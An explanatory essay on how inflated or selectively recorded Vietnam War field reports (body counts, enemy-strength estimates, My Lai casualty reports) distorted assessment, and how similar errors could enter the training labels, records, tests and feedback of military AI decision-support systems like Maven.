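# Battlefield metrics from Vietnam to AI decision support: how errors in field reports reach trained systems

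## Battlefield assessment and AI decision support: the background

Battlefield assessment means judging how a war is going, including whether an attack destroyed its target, whether a district is safe, and whether the enemy is getting weaker. Much of the evidence comes from field reports, which are records of events or conditions made by people on the spot, who usually belong to the force being assessed. The United States gathered a huge number of these reports during the Vietnam War, and many contained errors that suited the sender. Armed forces now also use AI decision-support systems, software that gathers and analyses data and gives findings or recommendations to a human decision-maker. A system that learns from field reports, or looks things up in them, can pick up their errors.

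### Why assessment in Vietnam leaned on statistics

In 1944 a commander in Normandy could track his progress on a map. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a dissertation by a serving US Army officer, lists what the Allies could count there: troops ashore, territory held, and Germans killed or captured. For three weeks in July they were reduced to counting hedgerows. Whatever they counted, everyone could also see whether the front line had moved.

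South Vietnam had no such line. American units could win a fight, leave, and find the enemy back in the same villages. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave that year's goals to General William Westmoreland, head of Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the US headquarters in Saigon. The goals included security for more of the population, but the one Westmoreland put first was attrition, which meant wearing down enemy forces as fast as they could put men into the field. Nobody could tell whether attrition was working without estimates of enemy losses and replacements.

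McNamara had made his name with statistical analysis for the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, and he wanted briefings full of figures. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press history of the war, casts doubt on the idea that he made the decisive difference. The military supplied the numbers gladly, and its briefings stayed heavily statistical long after he left.

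Daddis thinks the army counted much more than bodies, contrary to many histories. MACV's monthly "Measurement of Progress" reports covered force ratios, air sorties, weapons losses, road security and control of the population, among much else. One order, which the teaching archive DocsTeach reproduces as *MACV Directive 88*, lists 110 "assessment metrics". Daddis thinks the problem was closer to excess: the staff took McNamara's advice to measure whatever was measurable, and few people checked how well the data reflected the war.

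### Effort, effect and two ways to be wrong

Operation Attleboro, a hunt for a Viet Cong division in Tay Ninh province in the autumn of 1966, shows what the data could leave out. American aircraft flew more than 1,600 sorties and dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance. These figures are measures of effort, which count what one's own side did. A measure of effect estimates what changed as a result, and the change that mattered here was political, in who controlled the villages. By Daddis's account, Attleboro did not break the Viet Cong's hold on the province, and their troops came back once the Americans had left. Crane (2012), reviewing Daddis's book *No Sure Victory*, summarizes its argument as the story of a system that "mistook effort for progress".

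The Americans also reported inflicting 1,016 casualties on the division. That figure does describe an effect, but only on the enemy's fighting strength. Anyone who took it as a sign that the government was winning the province was using a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters, and a proxy can mislead even when it is accurate.

Inaccuracy has two main sources, which are easy to confuse because both can make the same people look good. Reporting inflation is the overstatement of results by people who gain from good results. Selection determines which events are recorded at all, and it can cause errors without any dishonesty. In late 1967, MACV found that its figures for South Vietnamese combat deaths covered only men who died soon after being hit. Adding those who died after reaching medical care raised the 1966 total by 26 per cent, from 9,469 to 11,953. Every death the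 clerks had listed was real, so more truthful reporting by them would not have corrected the total. *The War in Numbers* notes that the low figures had fed American complaints that the South Vietnamese were not doing their share of the fighting.

### One report on its way up

Ordinary field reports rarely leave enough of a trail to retrace. An exception came from Son My village, which included the hamlet of My Lai, on 16 March 1968. Two companies of Task Force Barker, a battalion-sized unit of the Americal Division, killed hundreds of villagers there and met almost no resistance. An army inquiry under Lieutenant General William Peers later reconstructed the day's messages, sometimes to the minute. The website Famous Trials hosts the chapter of the inquiry's report on how the facts stayed hidden.

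Part of the count came from a platoon of B Company, which accounted for 38 reported enemy dead. According to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in Famous Trials' *The Son My Village Incident*, few if any were likely to have been Viet Cong. When the task force asked how many women and children had died, the company commander said none had. The inquiry could not establish whether he knew this was false.

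C Company, in My Lai, was meanwhile reporting nearly everyone it killed as Viet Cong. It had reported 15 dead by 7.58 a.m. and 84 by about 8.30. At 8.40 the task force wrote in its journal that 69 Viet Cong had died at a map position inside the hamlet. It held that entry back for almost an hour, although it passed on every other enemy count that day at once. At 9.30 the 11th Brigade, the next level up, recorded the 69 as killed by artillery 600 metres outside the hamlet, and it sent this version to the division. The inquiry found no factual basis for the new cause of death and could not explain the new coordinates as a mistake. It inferred that someone wanted to avoid questions, because 83 enemy killed by small arms in one hamlet, with no American casualties and few captured weapons, would have looked odd.

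The task force logged no more dead for C Company after 8.40, leaving its total at 90, though the killing went on. With B Company's 38, the total was 128, the number of enemy dead announced at an official press briefing that day, as quoted in *1968 The My Lai Massacre*. Westmoreland congratulated C Company for having "dealt the enemy a heavy blow", according to the website Medic in the Green Time.

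The figure of 128 was far too high as a count of enemy dead and much too low as a count of all the dead. The inquiry put C Company's victims at 175 to 200 or more and found only three or four confirmed Viet Cong among them.

The division passed routine operational data to higher headquarters but kept the reports of dead civilians to itself. MACV added counts like this one to its totals for enemy losses. By 1967, it also added 35 for every 100 known dead to account for men who would later die of their wounds or be permanently disabled, so a count of 128 would become about 173. Officials in Washington worked from totals of this kind, which didn't show that part of the count rested on altered map coordinates.

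People at every level had something to gain from favorable reports. *The War in Numbers* says that a low count endangered a unit commander's promotion. The task force and the brigade could win notice because the division periodically asked for special reports on operations that seemed particularly successful. It requested one on this operation, and the task force commander described a battle that the inquiry called "pure fabrication". This practice also introduced selection bias, since a file of such reports contains no failures. The division got the credit in the press briefing. At MACV, Westmoreland blocked higher estimates of enemy strength in 1967 because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react. In Washington the pressure varied over time. McNamara was furious in October 1963 when a State Department bureau used the kind of statistics he favored to argue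 that the war was going badly. By December he was admitting that it was, and he stopped pressing for better figures.

My Lai is an extreme case, because officers there were hiding a crime and most inflated reports involved no such cover-up. But their reports went up the normal chain of command, and the levels above depended on them. That afternoon the brigade commander did order C Company, the unit that had done the killing, to go back, count the dead and find out how they had died, but the division commander cancelled the order.

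### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two social scientists, neither of them writing mainly about war, described this sort of failure in the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist, noticed that many economic relationships weakened in the turmoil of 1973–74, but that the breakdown looked worst in the quantities central banks had chosen as monetary targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he proposed that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In his own account, reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds that the regularity may have been real but dependent on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

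The psychologist Donald Campbell went further in a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011). He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the "more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that police solve. Under pressure to raise it, some departments failed to record complaints, which made the rate inaccurate. The pressure also distorted criminal justice itself, because burglars could earn lighter sentences by confessing to extra burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed. His last example is the Vietnam body count. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and his "law" is better read as a strong tendency.

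Both ideas apply fairly directly to trained systems. A trained model consists largely of statistical regularities in past data. If the data come from reporters under pressure, the model learns how reports related to events under that pressure, and this relation can change when the incentives change.

### What a decision-support system does

Decision-support systems go back to the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) explains that the early ones ran on elaborate, hand-written decision trees. Developers now increasingly train the software on large amounts of data, from which it learns patterns. In military use, a system may pick out vehicles in imagery, sort intercepted messages, combine many feeds into a picture of the battlefield, or rank possible courses of action. A bad pattern learned from bad records is harder to spot than a bad hand-written rule, which an expert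 could read and object to.

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, does most of these things. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to sort drone footage by computer. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it now combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one shared picture. It can list targets by type, rank them, identify the unit best placed to strike and suggest which munitions to use. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute, also lists collateral damage estimates and post-strike assessments among Maven's tools. It describes Maven as a platform that outside models plug into. Anthropic's Claude was one of these from late 2024. Klare reports that the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic over its refusal to work on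 autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

Use of Maven has grown quickly. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered the military to make Maven a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year. The contract ceiling exceeds $1 billion. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

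Much of this year's growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Officials credit Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. This figure measures effort, and it comes from the side that carried out the strikes. The White House said every target was a legitimate military one, while news media reported the destruction of civilian sites.

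### Four places where field reports can enter

A field report can get into a system like this as a training label, which is the answer attached to an example that a model learns from. An image of a bridge, for instance, might have the label "destroyed". If that label came from the unit that bombed the bridge, the model learns what that unit tends to claim about such images.

A field report can also be among the stored records that the system consults during use, such as a target file or a note of what a building is for. The model may then work perfectly and still give a wrong answer because the record is false or out of date.

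Testers score a system by comparing its output with what they believe happened. If that belief rests on exaggerated field reports, a model that has learned to exaggerate in the same way will score well.

The last way errors enter is through feedback after use, when troops or analysts report the result of a strike and the report shapes what the system proposes next. If someone wrongly reports a missile launcher as destroyed, it drops off the list, fewer people look at it, and no later record corrects the mistake. If developers then train the model on those records, they create a feedback loop in which the model's output affects what people record, and those records change the model.

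Public information only partly shows how much of this happens in Maven. The feedback route is the best documented. Klare writes that after an attack the system can review damage assessment reports and produce new target lists within minutes. This shows that reports influence the next round of targeting, but does not establish that anyone retrains a model on them. RUSI traces the strike on a school in Minab to faulty historical data, which is evidence for the stored-records route, at least in the targeting process around Maven.

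The other two routes are inference. A Pentagon official told Harper's conference audience that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data. The department is clearly considering such training, but he did not say what the data contain or who labelled them. Neither Klare nor RUSI describes the answers against which the Pentagon tests Maven. Wood and colleagues concede that any account of secret military systems involves some "educated guesswork", and they warn that a criticism of one kind of system may not apply to another. That warning has some force here because most of the inputs Klare names are sensor data, not reports written by lieutenants hoping for promotion. The comparison with Vietnam is closest where a person has to state what the sensor data mean or what a strike achieved.

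## Choosing what to count

Before anyone files a field report, someone has to decide what it should count. In 1964 the American advisers to the South Vietnamese navy chose to count the fishing boats that coastal patrols searched each month for weapons and other contraband, and they pressed for more searches. *The War in Numbers* cites the memoir of a Vietnamese officer who commanded the patrols. By his account, the pressure drew his vessels to crowded fishing grounds, where crews could search many boats quickly, and away from waters where they were more likely to come across the Viet Cong.

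The crews could have searched every boat they claimed, in which case an inspector checking their logs would have found nothing wrong. Suppose a crew can search thirty boats in a morning near a busy port but only three along an empty stretch of coast. The morning near the port scores ten times as high on the advisers' measure, even if the only boat carrying rifles is on the empty stretch. The case rests on the memory of one man, who belonged to the force the advisers were judging, but the incentive he describes follows directly from the measure.

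The number of weapons seized would have been closer to the patrols' purpose, but harder to interpret. A month without seizures might mean that the patrols had scared the smugglers off, or that the smugglers had learned where the patrols went.

### Lost men and captured weapons

In the ground war of the early 1960s, the Americans cared most about two ratios. One compared the number of government and Viet Cong troops killed or captured, and the other compared the weapons each side took from the other. *The War in Numbers* rates the weapons figures as much more reliable. That makes sense, because an officer can ask to see a captured rifle, and a lost one is missing from its unit's inventory. Enemy dead often lay where nobody could count them, and units could easily exaggerate their number.

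The weapons ratio was still a proxy. It was most informative about an insurgency that armed itself with weapons taken from the government, and would become less informative if supplies came in from outside. It could not show whom the villagers obeyed. Even so, it was more reliable than most of the alternatives. As the war escalated after 1964, the Americans came to rely mainly on figures for each side's strength and losses, most of which were flawed.

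### Who counts as dead, and who as a soldier

Some of the trouble came from definitions. MACV's first count of South Vietnamese combat deaths left out men who died later of their wounds. American record-keepers often made the same distinction, listing men who died at once as "killed in action" and the others as "died of wounds". Anyone who mistook the narrow count for all combat deaths could also get the trend wrong. The narrow count showed more deaths in the first eleven months of 1967 (9,641) than in all of 1966 (9,469), while the full count showed fewer (11,513 against 11,953).

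The official count of Americans killed by hostile action in 1973, by contrast, is too high. It is 237, and the true number is 19. The government was reluctant to declare a man dead without his body, and it often treated the date of the declaration as the date of death, so the 1973 total includes men who had died years earlier.

South Vietnamese troop strength meant the number of names on unit rosters. Some belonged to "ghost" soldiers, whose pay the unit commander pocketed. Westmoreland estimated that ghosts might make up 10 per cent of the force, and the American adviser John Paul Vann estimated 20.

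### The 1967 dispute over enemy strength

The most serious argument about a definition concerned the enemy's order of battle, the list of enemy units and their estimated strength. If attrition was working, the total on this list should fall. MACV's staff predicted that enemy losses would soon overtake replacements, a moment they called the "crossover point".

*The War in Numbers* gives the four groups into which MACV divided the enemy in January 1966:

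| Group | MACV's figure, January 1966 | Treatment in October 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular combat troops | 79,600 | Kept in the total |
| Support troops | 16,911 | Kept, with a higher figure |
| Irregulars (village guerrillas and part-time militias) | 103,573 | Guerrillas kept, with a higher figure; militias dropped |
| Political (party members and administrators) | 39,175 | Dropped |

Only the first figure came close to being reliable. The figures for irregulars and political cadres were barely guesses, despite their precision. MACV raised the irregulars to 112,760 in May 1966 and repeated that exact number until October 1967. It left the political figure unchanged throughout. By September 1967 these two numbers made up just over half of the enemy's supposed total. The CIA analyst George Allen said that the estimate for irregulars had never been more than a guess his own team made in Saigon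 in early 1962. His remark appears in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history that Ford, a former CIA officer, wrote for the agency.

The CIA thought the real total was much higher. Sam Adams, its most diligent researcher on the subject, put it at 600,000 in December 1966. The agency's official estimators did not go that far, but in January 1967 they thought the irregulars alone had probably reached 250,000 to 300,000. In May the CIA told the State Department that the total was probably around 500,000.

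MACV's own intelligence chief, Major General Joseph McChristian, was also moving toward higher estimates. His revision that May would have roughly doubled the political figure and raised the count of guerrillas and militias by more than half. Westmoreland blocked this increase. Some of the army's own specialists therefore sided with the CIA, so the dispute was not simply between civilians and soldiers.

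By then the press had the figure of 297,000, which became a ceiling for MACV's estimates. At conferences that summer, MACV's analysts used the lowest figures they could find any argument for, but the total was still well over 400,000. Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, McChristian's successor, told his officers that headquarters would not accept a total "in excess of the current strength figure carried by the press". General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, feared that reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from an increase. He and Westmoreland suggested leaving the militias out of the count.

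In September George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, led a team to Saigon to settle the matter. According to Ford, Carver cabled home that MACV was stonewalling, "obviously under orders", and would not accept a figure above 298,000. Robert Komer, who ran the American side of the pacification programme, opposed giving any number for the irregulars because doing so would produce a "politically unacceptable total over 400,000".

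After three days Carver gave way. The compromise of 14 September put enemy troops at 249,000, listed 85,000 political cadres separately, and gave no figure for the militias. Participants disagree about whether Richard Helms, the CIA's director, ordered Carver to concede. Helms said in 1992 that he did not remember doing so, but that Carver already knew his view that it "didn't mean a damn what particular figures were agreed to".

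MACV's September summary, the last to use the old categories, gave a total enemy strength of 295,840. The October summary gave 235,852. The figures for guerrillas and support troops had risen significantly, but MACV had removed the militias and political cadres from the count, so the total fell by almost 60,000. MACV then told the press that enemy strength had dropped.

The national intelligence estimate of 13 November gave an even lower figure, 208,000 at most. The July 1966 estimate had given about 285,000 to 305,000. The new estimate gave the smaller total in its conclusions, at the front, and described the enemy's whole organisation as "considerably greater" in the discussion section. A week later Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that the enemy's strength was declining.

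The change also distorted the attrition calculation. Next month's strength equals this month's strength plus recruits minus losses only if every figure covers the same groups of people. If units kept reporting dead militiamen as enemy dead, MACV was subtracting them from a total that did not include them.

Pressure for a low total affected the remaining categories too. In August 1967 Davidson told his officers that the figures for combat strength, and guerrillas in particular, "must take a steady and significant downward trend", because he was convinced this was true. On 31 January 1968, as the Communists launched the Tet Offensive across South Vietnam, MACV listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese army units in the South. It revised that January figure to 77,800 within a month and to 93,501 by July, which means the original count had missed two men in five. MACV made the first correction so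 quietly that it does not seem to have reached even the White House.

*The War in Numbers* suggests that an honest count in January might have led people to take warnings of an offensive more seriously. Ford puts more weight on the optimism of senior officials, who tended to discount any report that contradicted it. If he is right, they might have discounted an honest count too.

### The case for Westmoreland's total

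MACV had a respectable argument for leaving the militias out. A part-time member of a hamlet defence group is not equivalent to an infantryman, and a total that counts both has no clear military meaning. MACV also pointed out that it had little hard intelligence on the militias. R. Jack Smith, who headed the CIA's analytical branch in 1967, later defended the compromise because he thought it would have been dishonest to insist on the higher figure when the evidence for it was "spongy". Carver argued afterwards that the enemy's failure to follow up the Tet attacks showed that the agreed numbers were about right.

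Westmoreland was still resisting the idea of counting the militias in May 1968, according to a cable listed by the historian Edwin Moïse, who also wrote *The War in Numbers*. So the argument was more than an excuse invented for one press release. In 1982 CBS broadcast a documentary accusing the command of deception, and Westmoreland sued. The trial of 1984–85 brought out many documents. Moïse thinks the programme established the distortion fairly well but assumed too readily that the president knew nothing about it. He also notes that the political scientist James Wirtz reads the dispute as a disagreement between organisations about who was a combatant. Wirtz suggests that MACV's figures for combat forces were too high, an idea Moïse calls preposterous.

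Another defence makes the omission harder to justify. Daddis's later chapter in *Battlefields* (2024) argues that Westmoreland never pursued attrition alone. He wanted to destroy the Viet Cong's political organisation as well as its main units, and he expected the last battle to be "for the hamlets themselves". The militias and political cadres were the enemy in the hamlets, so a commander with that strategy had good reason to keep an estimate of them, even a rough one in a separate column.

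MACV removed the categories just as better estimates were about to raise their numbers, and presented the result as a decline. The change of definition would have been fair if MACV had recalculated its earlier totals to match. The argument about militias also doesn't explain the figures for January 1968, which concerned regular troops whom everyone agreed to count.

McChristian and Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who headed MACV's order-of-battle section, testified at the trial that they had thought the true number was much higher. According to George Allen, Colonel Daniel Graham, who had defended the 300,000 limit in Saigon, told him years later that "of course" he had not believed it. Allen was a party to the dispute, but the two army witnesses had less reason to side with the CIA.

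### Many measures and no agreed strategy

Even with a good estimate of enemy strength, MACV would not have known how much weight to give it among everything else it measured. Daddis argues in his dissertation that this was because few MACV officers knew how to judge progress against an insurgency and the army never agreed on a strategy. Counting enemy dead made sense when Americans were fighting North Vietnamese regiments in the Central Highlands, but it was little help in telling whether a village in the Mekong Delta was getting free of the Viet Cong. MACV pursued both goals without telling field commanders which came first.

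Daddis takes the idea of a "dominant indicator" from the political scientist Scott Gartner. A modern battlefield produces more information than anyone can absorb, so an organisation judges itself by a few central numbers. Daddis thinks MACV never found suitable ones. Senior officers disagreed about which to use. Lieutenant General Julian Ewell defended the body count, while Abrams, who succeeded Westmoreland, preferred the security of the population but never revised MACV's metrics.

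Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, relies heavily on Daddis and reports that more than 180 metrics reached the American command. He is more pessimistic about the remedy. He thinks good numbers do not make a strategy, and that any indicator becomes less reliable when it is used as a target. He argues that Westmoreland's worst errors about attrition concerned how many casualties the enemy would accept and how far the enemy could limit them by refusing to fight. Counts of bodies or troops measure neither. Askonas is persuasive about the war as a whole, but some measures still do less damage than others. For example, the navy's advisers could have stopped rewarding searches in crowded waters even without a strategy for winning the war.

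### The label defines the task

MACV could collect dozens of measures without ranking them. Model developers who care about several things usually have to decide how much each one counts, because training needs a single quantity to improve, called the objective. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, argue that this decision is a value judgement even when it looks technical.

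They also show that it matters whether a value is treated as a goal or a limit. A city can let a transport company maximise profit as long as it provides some minimum service to poor neighbourhoods, or it can tell a public agency to maximise access within a budget. Both arrangements include access and cost, but the company will tend to provide only the minimum service. By the same reasoning, if a targeting system were built to maximise the number of targets per day within a limit on expected civilian deaths, nothing in its objective would favour staying well below that limit.

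In the most common kind of training, a model learns to match labels. Call the label L and the thing that matters Y. Given enough data, a model trained to minimise squared error learns the average label for cases with features x, written E[L | x]. As an estimate of Y, this is off by E[L | x] − E[Y | x], and more examples of the same kind do not shrink that gap. A model trained on the 1964 patrol logs to find the routes with the most boats searched would recommend the crowded fishing grounds. It would be accurate about the number of searches, but that number may not measure what matters.

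The best-known real case comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product. Its developers wanted to identify need but trained it to predict the cost of care. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and the software underestimated how ill they were.

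*Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints the details. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. They asked whether Black and White patients with the same risk score were equally sick on average, and found that they were not. At the 97th percentile of risk, the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

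The researchers then simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

A quick look at spending would not have exposed the problem, because Black patients in the sample cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540. But they had 58 per cent more active chronic illnesses, an average of 1.9 against 1.2, and only 12 per cent more spending. The bills, like the patrol logs, could be perfectly accurate, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity test would have passed cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity.

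The study had practical consequences. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that his team was working with the developer on the problem, and he urged companies to audit such products before using them on patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that a corrected version was both fairer and more accurate. It also cautions that the findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre, although Obermeyer and his colleagues considered the design typical of the industry. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports that Congress asked a federal health agency in 2020 to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms.

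Researchers have since turned the lesson into routine questions and tests. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* tells reviewers to ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool that compares possible labels before anyone trains a full model. Its developers sampled 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of their data, with equal numbers from each race, and labelled them by total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions. They report that a sample of this size was enough to identify the least biased label.

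An army could run a similar comparison on a small set of villages or strikes if it had more than one candidate label. The hospital already had diagnoses and blood tests to compare with its bills. An army would probably have to collect a second label for whether a village is secure, using people who did not write the first.

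## Judging whether a count is inflated: the body count

MACV seldom had a second record of enemy dead to check a count against. The unit that did the killing usually did the counting too, and superiors judged its commander partly by the result. The evidence that counts were inflated is therefore indirect, mostly officers' later admissions and a few figures that should be consistent with each other but aren't.

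The body count predates the Vietnam War. *Body counts and "success" in the Vietnam and Korean Wars* (Gartner and Myers, 1994) compares its use in both wars. From the spring of 1951, the fighting in Korea, like the fighting in Vietnam, was not mainly about territory, so commanders had no moving front line by which to judge progress.

### How MACV arrived at a total

After a fight, soldiers looked over the ground if they could and counted the bodies they took to be enemy. They radioed the number to battalion headquarters, which passed it up through brigade and division to Saigon. MACV was determined to present a figure for enemy losses and to say it was based on data. *The War in Numbers* calls the body count by far the most important source for that figure.

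MACV then added its allowance for enemy wounded who would die later or never fight again. The allowance was initially 28 for every 100 known dead and later rose to 35. A month with 1,000 reported bodies would be recorded as 1,280 losses under the old rule and 1,350 under the new one. Estimated enemy losses would therefore rise by 5.5 per cent between two such months, even though the units had reported the same number of bodies.

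The allowance also went to the wrong places, because it was a fixed 35 per cent of the reported count and so added most where units reported most, honestly or not. A commander who made up 100 bodies added 135 to the total. If an air strike on a forest killed fifty people but nobody went there to report the bodies, the allowance added nothing.

### Why the numbers went up

An officer could lose a promotion over a low count, and some feared being relieved of command. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, an essay about a retired general who surveyed his colleagues on the war, quotes one of them as writing that many commanders "resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief". Another general said he never believed the reports of one of his division commanders.

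Commanders also had little time. Askonas puts a field command at six or twelve months, too short to build up local government or win villagers over to it. The body count was the one measure an officer could reliably raise before he left. He could do that honestly, by going after the enemy more often and neglecting other work, but this put American soldiers at risk. One of the generals shuddered to think how many had died on missions to count bodies.

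Norman Schwarzkopf, who led American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, had commanded a battalion in Vietnam. He said in 1991 that he and other officers "all knew that we had lied about body count". According to his account in *The War in Numbers*, someone would radio after a battle to ask for the count. When he said he didn't know, the caller would tell him to make up a number because the unit had to report something, and eventually he would say 250 just to be left alone.

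The caller in that story asks for any number, not necessarily a high one, because the reporting system has no way to record "not known". A figure invented this way is harder to correct than an ordinary exaggeration, because there was never a real count for an analyst to scale back to. The story is one man's recollection after about twenty years, though he had nothing obvious to gain by telling it.

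*The War in Numbers* says that officers also commonly counted civilians caught in the crossfire as enemy troops. Robert Gard, whom Askonas quotes from a television history of the war, thought this would tend to happen wherever the body count was the measure of success. Recounting the graves would not reveal this error, because the number of bodies would match the report.

Askonas also mentions double-counting. Suppose a helicopter crew and an infantry company both fire on the same ten men, and each reports ten dead. If headquarters adds the reports, it gets twenty, although both units reported honestly.

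Commanders differed in how hard they pressed for high body counts. General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer that he didn't know his division's count and "didn't care a hell of a lot", according to HistoryNet. His officers presumably had less reason to inflate their counts than officers whose generals pressed for high numbers.

The Vietnamese communists also inflated their counts. Le Duan, the leader of the Vietnamese Communist Party, set extremely high targets for enemy casualties in each campaign. A poster in DocsTeach's *Viet Cong Army Propaganda* claims 28,108 enemy killed in 1962 and the first three months of 1963, including 222 American advisers. DocsTeach gives the actual deaths as 10,122 South Vietnamese soldiers and 109 Americans, which makes the poster's total nearly three times as high as the real one. The true gap was probably wider, because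 DocsTeach seems to have compared fifteen months of claims with two full years of deaths. Its figure of 109 Americans matches the two-year total in *The War in Numbers*, which lists 31 killed by hostile action in 1962 and 78 in 1963.

The same thing happens in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases* combines 4,609 reports of military and civilian losses and fits a statistical model that allows for different kinds of bias in the sources. The results suggest that both sides overestimate the other's losses in personnel, and that Russian sources underestimate Russia's own. This method needs several sources with different interests, but for most firefights in Vietnam, headquarters had only the report of the American or South Vietnamese unit that had been there.

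### Deaths that nobody counted

*The War in Numbers* argues that American or South Vietnamese troops had a chance to count fewer than half of the Communist soldiers who died. Their comrades carried some of the bodies away. Disease must have killed many others. The Americans also relied heavily on artillery and bombing, and their troops could seldom inspect the target afterwards. In 1968, American fighter-bombers and B-52s used about 794,000 tons of munitions on South Vietnam.

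Some of the shelling had no known target. Douglas Kinnard, the general whom the History News Network essay praises, took command of the artillery of II Field Force, a corps-sized formation, in May 1969. He asked to see whoever was choosing the "intelligence targets" on his map. A first lieutenant showed him how he picked random points in the areas open to night firing and measured their coordinates. Targeting in that zone had worked this way for several months.

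If those shells killed anyone, probably nobody was around to count the bodies. The records could also mislead later readers, who would naturally assume that coordinates labeled "intelligence target" were based on some intelligence.

### Kinnard's survey of the generals

Kinnard was well placed to ask about the numbers because he had been chief of operations analysis on MACV's operations staff in 1966–67. By 1974 he was a professor of political science at the University of Vermont, and he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 army generals who had commanded in South Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. Jones (2026), in an essay on the resulting book, explains that Kinnard chose only generals who had led combat formations, from separate brigades up to MACV. Kinnard based the questions on their direct experience and promised them anonymity.

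Accounts differ on how many generals replied. A bookseller's description of Kinnard's *The War Managers* gives 67 per cent, but it also misdates the survey to 1947. *Second thoughts on Vietnam War* (1977), a Stars and Stripes report from the time of the book's publication, gives 64 per cent, as does Jones. The lower figure, about 111 generals, is better supported.

Of those who replied, 61 per cent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent called the kill ratio, which compares enemy dead with one's own, a "misleading device to estimate progress". In added comments, one respondent described the false reporting as "a blot on the honor of the Army", and others called the counts worthless or blatant lies.

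About 68 of the 111 generals who responded, or 61 per cent, said the body count was "often inflated". If none of the generals who didn't respond would have agreed, the share among all 173 would be 39 per cent, and if all of them would have, it would be 75 per cent. Even 39 per cent is a lot of generals to say this about their own army. But a general could have given that answer whether counts were usually 10 per cent too high or usually double the true number. The respondents had also commanded brigades or larger formations, so they had mostly received body counts from subordinates and had seldom made them.

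Hindsight may have affected the replies. By 1974 the American combat units had left, and 53 per cent of the respondents thought the war had not been worth the effort or should never have gone beyond sending advisers. Someone who regrets a war may remember its reports as worse than they were. These generals could also be wrong about things they knew well. In their replies, 57 per cent called the South Vietnamese army adequate and gave it a better than even chance of holding out, but it collapsed the next year.

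That was a forecast, though, and a general who forecast badly could still remember correctly that his subordinates sent him numbers he didn't believe. The answers also reflected badly on the army where the respondents had spent their careers. Anonymity probably made candour easier. After the book appeared, Westmoreland telephoned Kinnard several times to find out which general had made a particular comment, but Kinnard refused to tell him. When CBS subpoenaed the questionnaires in 1983 for its defence against Westmoreland's libel suit, Kinnard hired lawyers to keep them private.

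The Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism*, which Westmoreland ordered in 1970 as the army's chief of staff, is less likely to be distorted by hindsight because it drew on serving officers while the war was still going on. They too complained of pressure to send up inaccurate and over-optimistic reports, including body counts.

All this makes it hard to doubt that inflation was common. None of it gives a size for the error in any particular count.

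### Operation Speedy Express

Someone who can't recount the bodies can compare the count with something that should rise with it. Captured weapons are the obvious choice because a headquarters can ask to see them.

In Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968–69, the 9th Infantry Division under Major General Julian Ewell reported 10,899 Viet Cong dead and 2,579 captured. According to Askonas, the division found only 748 weapons. That is one weapon for every fourteen or fifteen reported dead.

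How suspicious this is depends on the share of dead fighters, r, that troops would normally find with a weapon. If every weapon came from a body, 748 weapons imply about 748/r enemy dead. If troops found a weapon with one body in four, the division killed about 3,000. If they found one with one body in ten, it killed about 7,500. Anyone defending the full count of 10,899 has to believe that r was just under 7 per cent. We can't calculate the true number of dead this way without a measured value of r.

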